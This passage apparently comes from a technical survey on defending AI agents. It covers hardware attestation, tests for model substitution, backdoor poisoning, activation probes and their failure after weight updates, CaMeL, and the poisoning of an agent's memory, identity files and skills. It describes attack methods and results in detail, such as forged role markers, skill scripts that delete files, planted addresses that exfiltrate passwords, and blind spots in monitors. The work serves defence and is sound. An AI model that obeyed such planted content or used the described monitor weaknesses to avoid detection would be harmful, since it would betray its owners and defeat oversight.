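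The tested checks were weaker than the word "attestation" suggests. The monitor identified the tool by its module and function name, so altered code under the same name would presumably pass. For a commercial model such as GPT-4o-mini, whose weights the researchers could not read, it can only have compared names. It also checked only the first agent to receive a request, not any agents that agent passed the work to. A separate software package from the same project lets the receiving organisation compare a signed report from the calling agent's host with the approved record. This comparison will reveal a changed prompt unless the host is compromised and signs a false report.

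*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system meant to work even if the cloud operator is hostile. Omega runs agents in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the host cannot read it. The virtual machine is connected to a graphics processor with similar protection. The hardware measures a small monitor before launch, and the chain of measurements starts with this monitor. A user checks the platform's report once, before sending any data. Omega then measures the model, its adapters and the agent's code when a request first needs them, and stores the results. For each later request, it measures only the input, the user's policy and the output, and combines these measurements with the stored ones in a signed report.

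Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6, the agent 1.6 and the input and output about 0.2, so most of the delay falls on the first request. On web tasks with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each turn took on average 7% longer than on ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers, a lighter form of isolation. These figures exclude the time to compute measurements.

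Bodea and colleagues ran these tests without the verified start-up sequence and without the hardware privilege levels that are supposed to separate agents from the monitor. They estimate that the privilege levels would add at most 0.03% to a task's duration. They also used an automated prover to show that if a report is valid, a genuine Omega instance produced the result. That proof covers the protocol and assumes that the hardware's attestation works. They exclude physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing.

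The same approach may suit phones and other devices that run agents locally. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) runs the agent, the model and outside applications in separately attested virtual machines, with less than 5.15% overhead. The researchers measured the overhead on a prototype board because no commercial hardware yet supported the Arm technology they used.

### When the model is behind an API

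A customer who uses a model through an API can hash the prompt, the tool definitions and the harness, but not the weights. The model's name is weak evidence that it is still the approved model. Su and colleagues cite Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2024), who found that a commercial service's behaviour changed substantially within months while its name stayed the same.

The alternative is a statistical test. The customer sends a fixed set of requests while the approved model is in service, records the answers, and later sends the same requests again. One changed answer means little, because many services choose words partly at random, so the test has to compare how often each kind of answer occurs. In the proof by Su and colleagues, the number of requests that suffices for an error rate below δ is

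N ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2/δ)

For a 5% error rate, this gives about 740 requests if the two models differ by 10 percentage points, and about 74,000 if they differ by one. These are low estimates because they assume the customer knows which kind of answer differs most between the models, which nobody knows about a replacement they have never seen. If the new model differs only on requests that contain a trigger, and one request in 10,000 does, the customer needs about 10,000 requests on average to see the difference once.

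Asking questions chosen to distinguish models helps somewhat. Su and colleagues tested this method, called fingerprinting, with 40 questions. It identified the right model out of three candidates 76.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. On 37.5% of the questions, two of the models gave identical answers even though one had about 4.5 times as many parameters as the other. Ordinary benchmark scores can also mislead. When Qwen2.5-7B replaced Llama-3.1-8B, the share of accepted answers rose from 92.8% to 100%.

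Su and colleagues report that a 2025 audit of model APIs by Cai and colleagues also found that statistical tests need many queries and miss subtle substitutions. Cai and colleagues propose that providers run models in protected hardware instead. Customers would then receive evidence about the weights without seeing them, but only if the provider agreed to supply it.

### What a matching manifest leaves open

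A mismatch shows that a component changed, but someone still has to decide whether the change is harmful. Su and colleagues reworded a system prompt and installed a minor software update. Neither change affected any of the agent's decisions, but the manifest check failed both times. A team that edits its prompts every day would get an alert every day. If it started approving them unread, it would approve a malicious edit too.

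A matching hash or valid signature shows only that the component is the one somebody approved. Bodea and colleagues list model attestation as Omega's defence against backdoors, and it stops a cloud operator from substituting a backdoored model. But if the approved weights already contained the backdoor, the hashes still match and the signature is still valid. Finding that backdoor requires testing the weights themselves or the model's internal signals.

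The office assistant would have passed a manifest check when it paid the supplier's €9,000 invoice, because only its memory had changed. Once the company approved the retrained model, the manifest would have listed a model with the bad habit as the approved one.

Including the whole memory store in the manifest would not help, because the store's hash changes whenever the agent saves a note. Hashing suits only entries that should stay fixed. Omega instead encrypts each memory record with a counter, so that the cloud operator cannot alter a record or restore an old version unnoticed. It would also protect the note containing the supplier's false claim, because the assistant wrote that note itself.

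## Detecting manipulation in the model's weights and activations

Hashes cannot reveal a backdoor in the approved weights, so finding one requires testing the model's behaviour or examining its activations. Activations depend on the prompt, the retrieved memories and the weights, so a monitor that reads them can detect manipulation that began in any of the three. But such a monitor is fitted to one set of weights and can fail without any visible sign when those weights change.

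### How weights come to be manipulated

An attacker can influence the weights at several stages. Before training, they can publish text that a developer is likely to collect as training data. After training, they can alter a model or adapter and offer it for download. Once an agent is in use, its owner may fine-tune it on records that a poisoned memory has contaminated, as in the office example.

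An attacker may need very few documents to poison a model's original training data. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included a few documents designed to make them produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. This suggests that an attacker needs a roughly fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the data. However, producing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, and leading commercial models are much larger than those tested. The study leaves open whether so few documents could teach a larger model something more complicated, such as leaking files on cue.

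Reading a model's weights does not reveal a backdoor, because no single weight stands for a rule such as "pay this supplier". Each behaviour depends on a great many weights, and each weight contributes to many behaviours. A file of changed weights therefore looks much the same whether training taught the model a bank's writing style or a hidden response to a trigger.

### Searching for a trigger

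The simplest behavioural test is to guess the trigger. A tester sends the model the same requests with and without a candidate phrase, such as a date or a company name, and looks for changes in the responses that the phrase doesn't justify. A negative result rules out only the phrases tried. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, so nobody can try them all.

If the weights are open, a scanner can use the model itself to narrow the search for a backdoor's trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that works because backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. It gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then checks which fragments cause unusual patterns in its attention (the weighting of earlier words) and output probabilities. The scanner doesn't need to know the trigger or the hidden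 behaviour in advance, and it recovered working triggers for several kinds of backdoor. It is presumably less effective if the model memorised little of the poisoned data.

Scanners also need a very low false positive rate, because most models are probably clean. If 5 of 1,000 downloaded models contain a backdoor, a scanner that finds all five and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag about 25 models, of which about 20 are clean. Someone will have to investigate all of them.

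A company that fine-tunes a model can also compare the result with its parent model. Subtracting one set of weights from the other shows where training changed the weights and by how much, but not how those changes affect the model's behaviour. Sending both models the same requests and examining the answers that differ is more informative. For the office assistant, those requests would have to include a large invoice with no approval. The comparison also can't find a backdoor that the parent already had.

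### Checking a sample of the weights on a device

Someone can also replace a model after the vendor has installed it on a phone or other device. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) checks for this while the device is in use. The processor's secure area is too small to hold the whole model, so the system tests a random sample of the model's layers.

Before shipping the device, the vendor slightly adjusts the weights so that each network layer carries a watermark. When a network layer processes certain secret inputs, multiplying its output by a secret matrix gives a particular string of bits, which averages about 20 bits in length. The vendor stores the inputs for every network layer, so the secure area can test any of them without running the earlier ones. By default, it tests a few network layers after every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) the model generates, and a single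 wrong bit stops the model.

If an attacker has altered t of the model's L network layers and the system samples k in each round, the probability of escaping detection for r rounds is

P = [C(L − t, k) / C(L, k)]^r

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model has 36 network layers, of which the system samples four. An attacker who altered four would escape one round with a probability of 61%, and ten rounds, or 1,000 tokens, with a probability of 0.7%. Altering only one would give a 31% chance of escaping all ten rounds, so a small edit could easily survive a short conversation.

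The formula assumes that every alteration damages the watermark. In a test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, retraining four network layers on toxic conversations broke the watermark in all four. Retraining the whole model broke it everywhere, but about 85% of the bits still matched, which is why the system can't tolerate even one error. Zhang and colleagues did not test an edit designed to preserve the bits, but they argue that an attacker would need the encrypted inputs and matrix to make one. Hashing the sampled network layers would catch even such an edit.

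The check slowed the model by 8 to 9% on average, compared with 473 to 626% for running the whole model inside the secure area. The operating system and the hypervisor, the software that controls the operating system, must also be trusted to ensure that the model being tested is the one answering the user. An intact watermark, like a matching hash, does not rule out a backdoor in the vendor's own model.

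### How an activation probe works

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal signals while the model runs. For each token, every layer produces a hidden state, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. The probe converts the hidden state at one position in one layer into a score.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, built probes for prompt injection. They ran agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks, with attacks planted in some of the tool results. They recorded the hidden state h just before each of the agent's turns, when the model had processed the whole prompt but had not yet produced a word. Each recording received the label 1 if the latest tool result contained an injection, and 0 otherwise. The probe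 calculates

p = σ(w · h + b)

where w is a list of weights as long as h, b is a constant and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to bring p as close as possible to the labels, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

AgentDojo provided 92 combinations of task area, system prompt and attack type. Dong and colleagues trained their probes on eight of them and tested on 16 in which all three elements were new. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen exposed case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On eight open-weight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the probes scored between 0.934 and 0.979. These scores are slightly inflated because the researchers used the same test cases to choose the best layer for each model.

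The probes don't need much training data. A probe on Qwen3-8B scored 0.909 after training on 256 examples. Probes also scored 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma-4-31B against attacks that another language model had rewritten repeatedly until the agent obeyed them. But nobody optimised an attack to lower a probe's score, so it is uncertain how well the probes would resist an attacker who knows about them.

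A deployer who can reach a commercial model only through an API may still be able to use a probe by running a small open model alongside it and feeding it the same text. Dong and colleagues had Qwen3-8B process transcripts from other models' sessions, and its probe detected exposure about as well as each model's own probe did. Probing the small model covers the prompt and any retrieved memories, but it would not reveal a backdoor in the commercial model's weights, because the activations come from the small model.

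### Seeing an injection and acting on it

The label in these experiments records whether the model has seen an injection, not whether it will obey it. Dong and colleagues found that the two often don't match. A model's hidden states can clearly show exposure while the model still carries out the attacker's instruction.

They used this gap to build a defence. When the probe's score exceeds 0.5, the harness begins the model's reasoning with a short warning about injected instructions and keeps doing so for the next three turns. On a set of difficult attacks, this cut the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%, while success on ordinary tasks rose from 65.6% to 69.1%. Giving the warning at every turn was about as effective against attacks, but success on ordinary tasks fell to 54.3%. Exposure to an injection is a good enough reason to give a warning, since warning a model that would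 have resisted anyway does little harm. It is a worse reason to stop a task, because an agent that reads email all day may come across many injections and ignore them.

Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, tested whether probes can predict the action itself. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B on 280 AgentDojo cases. In 40 there was no attack, in 99 the model ignored an attack, and in 141 it chose a tool the attacker wanted. Sinha first trained a probe to separate the 141 unsafe cases from all the others. It flagged all 141 before the unsafe tool call, but it also flagged all 99 cases in which the model ignored the attack and 18 of the 40 clean ones. Its AUROC was 1.000 for recognising exposure to an attack, but only 0.672 for distinguishing attacks the model followed from those it ignored.

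Sinha then trained probes on the attacked cases alone, so that detecting exposure to an attack could no longer help them. The best probe reached 0.853, so the activations do contain some information about what the model will do next. The visible text contains about as much, since a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.855. When no user task appeared in both the training and test data, the probe scored 0.795 and the text classifier 0.780. Asking Qwen whether it would comply worked worse, at 0.615.

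The same training method had different effects on other models. On OLMo-2-7B, it produced a probe that detected both exposure and obedience. On Mistral-7B, the probe predicted obedience fairly well but tended to score resisted attacks lower than clean cases. An operator therefore can't tell from a single AUROC for "attack detection" whether a probe measures exposure or obedience, so tests need to report separate results for clean cases, resisted attacks and successful attacks.

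Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives a mathematical reason why text classifiers can do so well. A model's activations are A = f_θ(O), where O is everything the model has read and θ is its weights, so O and θ fully determine A. With fixed weights, an ideal classifier with access to all the text could therefore do at least as well as any probe. Real classifiers fall short of this ideal, so probes can still be more accurate or need less compute.

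But the argument depends on the weights θ staying the same. If someone alters them, the same text can produce different activations, and a text filter cannot detect the difference. This is the main reason to monitor activations as well as prompts and memory. Neither Sinha nor Dong and colleagues tested this case, because their attackers could plant text but could not alter the model.

### Turning a score into an alarm

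An operator has to choose a threshold score above which the probe raises an alarm. Operators usually run the probe on harmless cases that were not used to train it, then set the threshold so that only a small share score higher. If the operator accepts a false positive rate of 5%, for example, about 5 in 100 harmless cases may raise an alarm.

A small sample can't establish such a rate with any confidence. Gao uses a standard result to calculate the minimum number m of independent harmless cases:

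m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

Here α is the acceptable false positive rate and δ is the acceptable risk that the true rate exceeds α. At 95% confidence, the operator needs at least 59 cases for a 5% rate and 29 for a 10% rate. In a test on web agents, Gao had 23 cases and so could not set a threshold under these rules, even though the probe's AUROC was 0.874.

The operator also has to decide what counts as one case. An agent may call its model many times during a task, and each call gives the probe another chance to raise a false alarm. If each check has a false positive rate p and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n checks is

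1 − (1 − p)^n

If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, a harmless task with ten checks has a 40% chance of setting off an alarm. In practice the checks are rarely independent, because they process much of the same text, so the true chance may be lower, though not below 5%.

Gao applied fixed thresholds to several monitors. The table gives the share of harmful cases detected, with the actual false positive rate in brackets. The combined monitors use both activations and text.

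| Task and monitor | AUROC | Threshold set for 5% false alarms | Threshold set for 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests, combined | 0.957 | 64.2% (0.7%) | 74.2% (2.3%) |
| Future refusals, combined | 0.935 | 71.9% (2.4%) | 78.2% (9.1%) |
| Obeying an injection, combined | 0.799 | 2.6% (0%) | 57.9% (20.0%) |
| Obeying an injection, activations averaged over the prompt | 0.922 | 0% (0%) | 10.5% (0%) |

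The last monitor ranked cases well, yet at the stricter threshold it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed an injection. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, so it can be high even if a few harmless cases score above nearly all the harmful ones. Part of the contrast also arises because Gao calculated the AUROC of 0.922 on single attempts but the detection rates on groups of ten attempts at the same task.

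At the looser threshold, the combined monitor for injections raised twice as many false alarms as intended, and a monitor using activations alone raised nearly as many. Gao calculates that chance would rarely produce such a large excess, so the test tasks probably differed from those used to set the threshold. The evidence is limited to one 7-billion-parameter model, one type of attack and fewer harmful cases than the 40 Gao had planned. But real deployments also involve tasks that weren't used to set the threshold.

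### What happens when the weights change

A probe's weights w match the way one model represents information. Fine-tuning can change that representation. The old probe will still return a score for every prompt, but the score may no longer mean the same thing.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how often model updates degrade activation probes. Duan trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to recognise harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data and requests the model should refuse. Duan then updated the models in 12 ways and ran the old probes on the new versions. Some updates only quantised the model, storing its weights less precisely to save memory, while others fine-tuned it with adapters. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop and considered a probe unusable if its AUROC ended below 0.70.

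| Update | Large drops | Unusable probes |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with an adapter | 43% | 13.75% |
| Fine-tuning an already quantised model | 54% | 13.75% |

Across all the updates, probes for personal data had a large drop 57% of the time, compared with 8% for refusal probes. Duan did not test a probe for prompt injection, so it is unclear where one would fall in this range.

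The information usually remained in the activations. In a smaller test, new probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also found a repair that requires no new labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a mathematical map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies that map before running the old probe. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, under a lenient standard that counted a repair if it recovered half the lost AUROC or brought the probe back above 0.70.

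Another approach makes the probe less dependent on one model from the start. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) describe each text by the angles between its activation vector and those of several hundred reference texts. After a change of model, the operator runs the reference texts through the new model and keeps the old probe. Bakker and Louizos found that these probes held up better than ordinary ones after updates and could also work on an unrelated model. In one test of unsafe-response detection, AUROC was 0.949 on the original model and 0.864 on a different one. Some other transfers failed, even where a new probe trained on the second model would have worked.

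Duan's updates were all routine, but an attacker can choose changes that appear only when the input contains a trigger. Both remedies compare models on ordinary texts, which are unlikely to contain the trigger. The map or reference points could therefore fit the model's normal behaviour perfectly and still be wrong when the backdoor activates.

Some evidence suggests that probes can work on a model with a backdoor. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained probes on the activations of models in which they had planted backdoors. The training examples didn't include the triggers or the harmful behaviour, yet the probes predicted, with an AUROC above 0.99, when the models would misbehave. The researchers warned that their method of planting the backdoors might have made them unusually easy to detect. They also trained each probe on the backdoored model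 itself, so the result does not show that a probe trained on a clean model would still work after someone poisoned the weights.

An operator who changes the weights therefore has to retest the probes, preferably on cases with known answers. A good AUROC after repair does not justify keeping the old threshold, because the map can shift all the scores while preserving the ranking of cases.

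## Screening prompts and protecting standing instructions

Prompt defences are meant to stop an agent from obeying text that has no authority over it. A developer can train the model to rank its sources by authority. A deployer can screen incoming text, label it with its source, or keep it away from the model that chooses the agent's actions. Most of these defences treat the standing instructions as fully trusted, so an attacker who can edit the files containing those instructions can often bypass the defences.

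### Why a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

The markers that separate a system message from a tool result are ordinary tokens in the model's input, and the model has learned only from examples how to treat the text between them. Its attention calculation does not prevent a sentence in an email from outweighing the operator's rules. According to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a successful attack shifts the model's attention from the system prompt to the attacker's text. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which forged role markers in outside content lead an agent to treat that content as legitimate instructions.

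A perfect boundary between instructions and outside data would block some legitimate tasks. When a user asks a coding agent to follow the set-up steps in a README, for example, the agent has to act on instructions in an outside file. Wang, Li and colleagues point out that most benchmarks leave out such tasks, so defences that ignore every instruction in outside text look better than they are. They tested eight defences on a benchmark that includes these tasks. None combined strong security, good task performance and low delay, and some defences that restrict an agent's actions cost up to three times as much to run as an undefended agent.

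### Training the model to rank its sources

A developer can train a model on examples in which two sources conflict, such as a user's request and an instruction hidden in a web page, and reward it for following the source with more authority. This training adds no delay when the agent runs. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained through self-play to attack OpenAI's other models and find weaknesses to fix before wider release. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models were already scoring close to the maximum on the commonly used robustness tests.

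Developers now publish prompt injection test results in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic developed its current benchmark with the security company Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to TechFeed, it has 28 scenarios involving coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, with 1,130 attacks. The table gives the probability that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. Its figures come from the Claude Opus 5 system card, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

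| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic helped build the test on which its models came first, but a public tracker that Gray Swan launched later in 2026 also ranked them near the top. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, within 15 attacks, the rates were 2.3% and 2.5% for two Gemini 4 models, with Anthropic's models close behind, and 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Open-weight models generally did worse, which matters to a deployer who chooses one to inspect its weights.

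Attack success rates depend on where the agent works and how often the attacker can try. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without them and 57.1% with them. Anthropic reports much better results for Opus 5 in a browser. No attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

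Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI figures showing that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but 97.13% of indirect ones, so about 3 in 100 indirect attacks succeeded. An office assistant mostly faces indirect attacks, and an attacker whose email fails can send another. Google does not expect a permanent fix, according to Gavish (2026) in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*.

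A model's ranking of sources is stored in its weights, so fine-tuning can weaken it and, as Chen, Li and colleagues found, a backdoor can cancel it.

### Screening text with a classifier

A classifier estimates how likely each incoming message or tool result is to contain an injection. Some classifiers are small models trained for this purpose, which run quickly and use little compute. Others are large language models prompted to look for injected text. These use more compute but can catch subtler attacks.

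What the harness does after a detection affects how useful the agent remains. If it discards a whole email because of one suspicious line, the agent also loses the invoice it needed. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compares several defences on newly generated attack cases, which succeeded 17.5% of the time against an undefended agent. A classifier based on DeBERTa, a small language model, and PromptArmor, which uses a large language model, both reduced this to 7.5%. But the agent completed 40% of its tasks with the DeBERTa classifier and 90% with PromptArmor. Attacks on SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, also succeeded 17.5% of the time.

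All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so a rate of 7.5% may mean that only three attacks succeeded. Because the underlying model was recent, no attack in a selection of older cases succeeded even without a defence, so older tests can make an ineffective classifier look perfect.

An attacker who knows which classifier a company uses can also reword an injection until it passes. The supplier in the office example would not need to reword anything, since the email contained no command.

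### Labels and authenticated markers

A harness can usually identify where a piece of text came from, so it can label the text before the model reads it. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework in which the harness wraps each input in tags that identify it as, for example, a user's message or a tool's output. The harness also adds a short hash to the tags, computed from the content, origin and other details of the request. If the text no longer matches its hash, the harness can reject it and log the request for investigation.

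The prompt also instructs the model to distrust tagged content and follow the company's rules, such as a ban on processing confidential emails. Outside the prompt, a "behaviour certificate" lists the tools, files and commands the agent may use, and the harness enforces that list.

A valid hash shows that nobody changed the text after the harness labelled it. The supplier's email would have a valid hash too, because its claim was already false when the harness labelled it. The model can't reliably compute hashes, so the harness has to remove forged tags from incoming text before the model reads it.

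Neelou and colleagues write that the warnings in the prompt significantly reduce attack success, but they report no tests of the framework. They acknowledge that models may interpret the warnings differently and that small models may not reason well enough to apply them. The certificate's limits apply whether or not the model follows the warnings. An assistant whose certificate only allows it to read invoices cannot pay one, even if it wrongly treats the payment as approved. Someone else then has to make the legitimate payments.

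### CaMeL and the separation of control from data

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a design that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, uses one model to plan the work and another to read untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a task in which the agent has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him a message about a meeting.

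1. The privileged model receives the user's request but not the contents of the channel. It writes a three-line program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line. It stores the channel's messages and labels them with their source and with who may read them. The privileged model never receives them.
3. For the second line, the interpreter gives the messages to a quarantined model, which has no tools and has to return an email address. The interpreter labels the address as coming from an untrusted source.
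4. Before running the third line, the interpreter applies a policy, a short function that checks the tool, its inputs and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

Suppose an attacker posts an instruction in the channel to forward private files. The privileged model doesn't receive it, the quarantined model has no tools to carry it out, and the program contains no step that opens a file. The attacker may still get the quarantined model to return the wrong address. In that case, only the policy can stop the message, and a rule against sending to addresses from untrusted sources would also block the honest task, because Bob's real address comes from the same channel. The operator could ask the user to confirm the address or look it up in a trusted contact list.

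CaMeL therefore doesn't guarantee protection from every injection. It guarantees what *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls control-flow integrity, which means that only the user's request and other trusted information determine what steps the plan can contain. Untrusted data can still determine which planned branch the program takes. In the office example, the program might pay an invoice if finance has approved it and otherwise ask for approval. If the quarantined model reads the approval from the supplier's email, or from a note based on it, the program wrongly pays. A policy could prevent this by accepting approvals only from finance's own records.

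Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it runs. Their software can reject a program that disconnects a computer from the network without the required approval, and it reports the step that needs repair to the privileged model. A similar rule could require approval before every large payment.

The guarantee can also fail when one protected agent gives instructions to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents, one to coordinate, one to search a database and one to send messages. The coordinator's request to the messaging agent included a summary of job applicants' details, which still contained an injection from the database. The messaging agent's privileged model treated the injection as part of its user's instructions and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

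Their remedy sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. They tested it with five models on 949 attack cases each. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL on its own, and zero with separate channels. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed. A memory store could cause the same failure as the coordinator if the harness copied old notes into the privileged model's prompt.

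CaMeL makes agents less useful, partly because the privileged model has to write code for data it has not read. On 112 professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models. In *The Devil is in the Context*, the agent with CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate, 2.5%, but completed only 27.5% of its tasks.

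CaMeL also uses more tokens than an undefended agent. In *CapLite* (2026), it let through 20 of 13,935 attacks and used about 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for the undefended agent. CapLite, a simpler design that does not require the model to write its own security rules, stopped every attack and used 17,100 tokens per task. The two defences were equally useful, but under attack they completed only about 29% of tasks. An earlier comparison, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), found that a program that cleans tool results gave similar or better security than CaMeL with less than a fifth of the input tokens.

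There is no clear public evidence that any company runs CaMeL in a product. Pignati (2026) raised this question in *Ten Months After CaMeL, Where Are the Secure AI Agents?*, a February article for a security vendor. Neelou and colleagues consider the restructuring that CaMeL requires impractical for many applications.

### Standing instructions that the agent can edit

A malicious line in a standing-instruction file affects every later session, unlike a malicious email, which affects one task unless the agent saves something from it. CaMeL offers little protection against such a line because it treats the system prompt as trusted. If only the operator needs to change these files, the operator can make them read-only and list their hashes in the manifest. But many personal agents edit these files themselves to record what they learn about their owners.

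*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu et al., 2026) studied this problem in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent with full access to its owner's computer. The paper divides the agent's persistent state into three parts. Capability covers its skills, which are folders of instructions and executable scripts. Identity covers the files about its character, its owner and its operating rules. Knowledge is what it has learned, stored mainly in its memory file. These parts correspond to the tools, standing instructions and persistent memory. The study did not alter the weights.

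The researchers ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini connected to Gmail and the payment service Stripe, using their own accounts and Stripe's test mode. They designed 12 harmful outcomes, six of them leaks of private data and six actions that are hard to undo, such as issuing refunds or deleting emails. In most cases, they planted the malicious content in one session and made an ordinary-sounding request in another. They counted an attack as successful if the agent took the harmful action without first asking for confirmation. Each model faced 12 cases without poisoning and 76 with it, and the researchers averaged the results over five runs.

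| Model | No poisoning | Knowledge poisoned | Identity poisoned | Capability poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 44.2% | 33.1% | 55.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 80.8% | 63.1% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 83.3% | 75.4% | 71.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Average | 24.6% | 74.4% | 64.3% | 68.3% |

A false record of regular refunds, planted by the attacker, led the agent to treat a batch of refunds as routine. A false backup address planted in the owner's profile led it to upload passwords and access keys to the attacker. A skill for looking up internet addresses hid a script that deleted the agent's files. Opus 4.6 followed malicious text in a skill's description only 3.3% of the time, but it ran the malicious scripts every time because it did not inspect them.

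The models accepted 87.5 to 100% of the planted false knowledge and 65.4 to 96.2% of the planted changes to identity files. These rates may overstate the success of attacks through a web page or email, because the researchers sent their prompts through Telegram, a channel the agent uses to talk to its owner. Half the knowledge cases also placed the false information in the current conversation rather than in the memory file.

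Wang and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the agent's architecture rather than in any particular model. Poisoning raised the attack success rate on every model, but the results differed greatly between models, so the choice of model matters too. The tests covered one agent, with one part poisoned at a time, and all four models now have successors.

### Defences for the files

The researchers tried three defences on Sonnet 4.5, the model with the highest attack success rates. The first added facts about risk to the memory file, such as that refunds are irreversible. The second added safety principles to the operating rules. The third was a skill with a checklist for the agent, whose items included whether the owner had clearly asked for the action and whether anyone could undo it.

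| Defence | No poisoning | Knowledge poisoned | Identity poisoned | Capability poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Facts in memory | 8.3% | 35.8% | 36.2% | 76.9% |
| Principles in operating rules | 13.3% | 55.0% | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| Checklist skill | 1.7% | 17.5% | 9.2% | 63.8% |

The checklist worked best even against poisoned knowledge and identity files, probably because it applied just before the agent acted, whatever had prompted the action. But it could not stop a script that ran without the model reading it, and it had to be loaded at the start of each session. When the researchers installed the skill but let the agent decide when to use it, attacks on the knowledge file still succeeded 71.7% of the time. The study does not report how often the checklist interrupted legitimate requests.

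A fourth defence, "file protection", instructed the agent to show its owner any proposed change to its files that could affect future sessions, and to wait for approval. No technical lock enforced this. The researchers sent malicious updates and matching harmless ones, such as a new contact's details. The table gives the share of each that the agent wrote to its files.

| Model | Malicious, unprotected | Malicious, protected | Harmless, unprotected | Harmless, protected |
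|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.6% | 16.8% | 100% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.5% | 0% | 100% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 0% | 100% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 10.0% |

On average, the instruction reduced malicious updates from 87.0% to 5.0% and harmless ones from 100% to about 6%. Wang and colleagues conclude that protecting the files effectively stops the agent from learning. That may be too strong, because an agent that follows the instruction is supposed to wait, so the owner could still approve a harmless change. But the results show that the models could not tell which changes were safe, so the owner would have to review nearly all of them.

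A technical lock would not depend on the model following an instruction. For example, a separate program could hold the files and change them only with the owner's approval. An ordinary read-only setting would be weaker on OpenClaw, because an agent with full access to the computer may be able to switch it off.

### What prompt checks pass to the other layers

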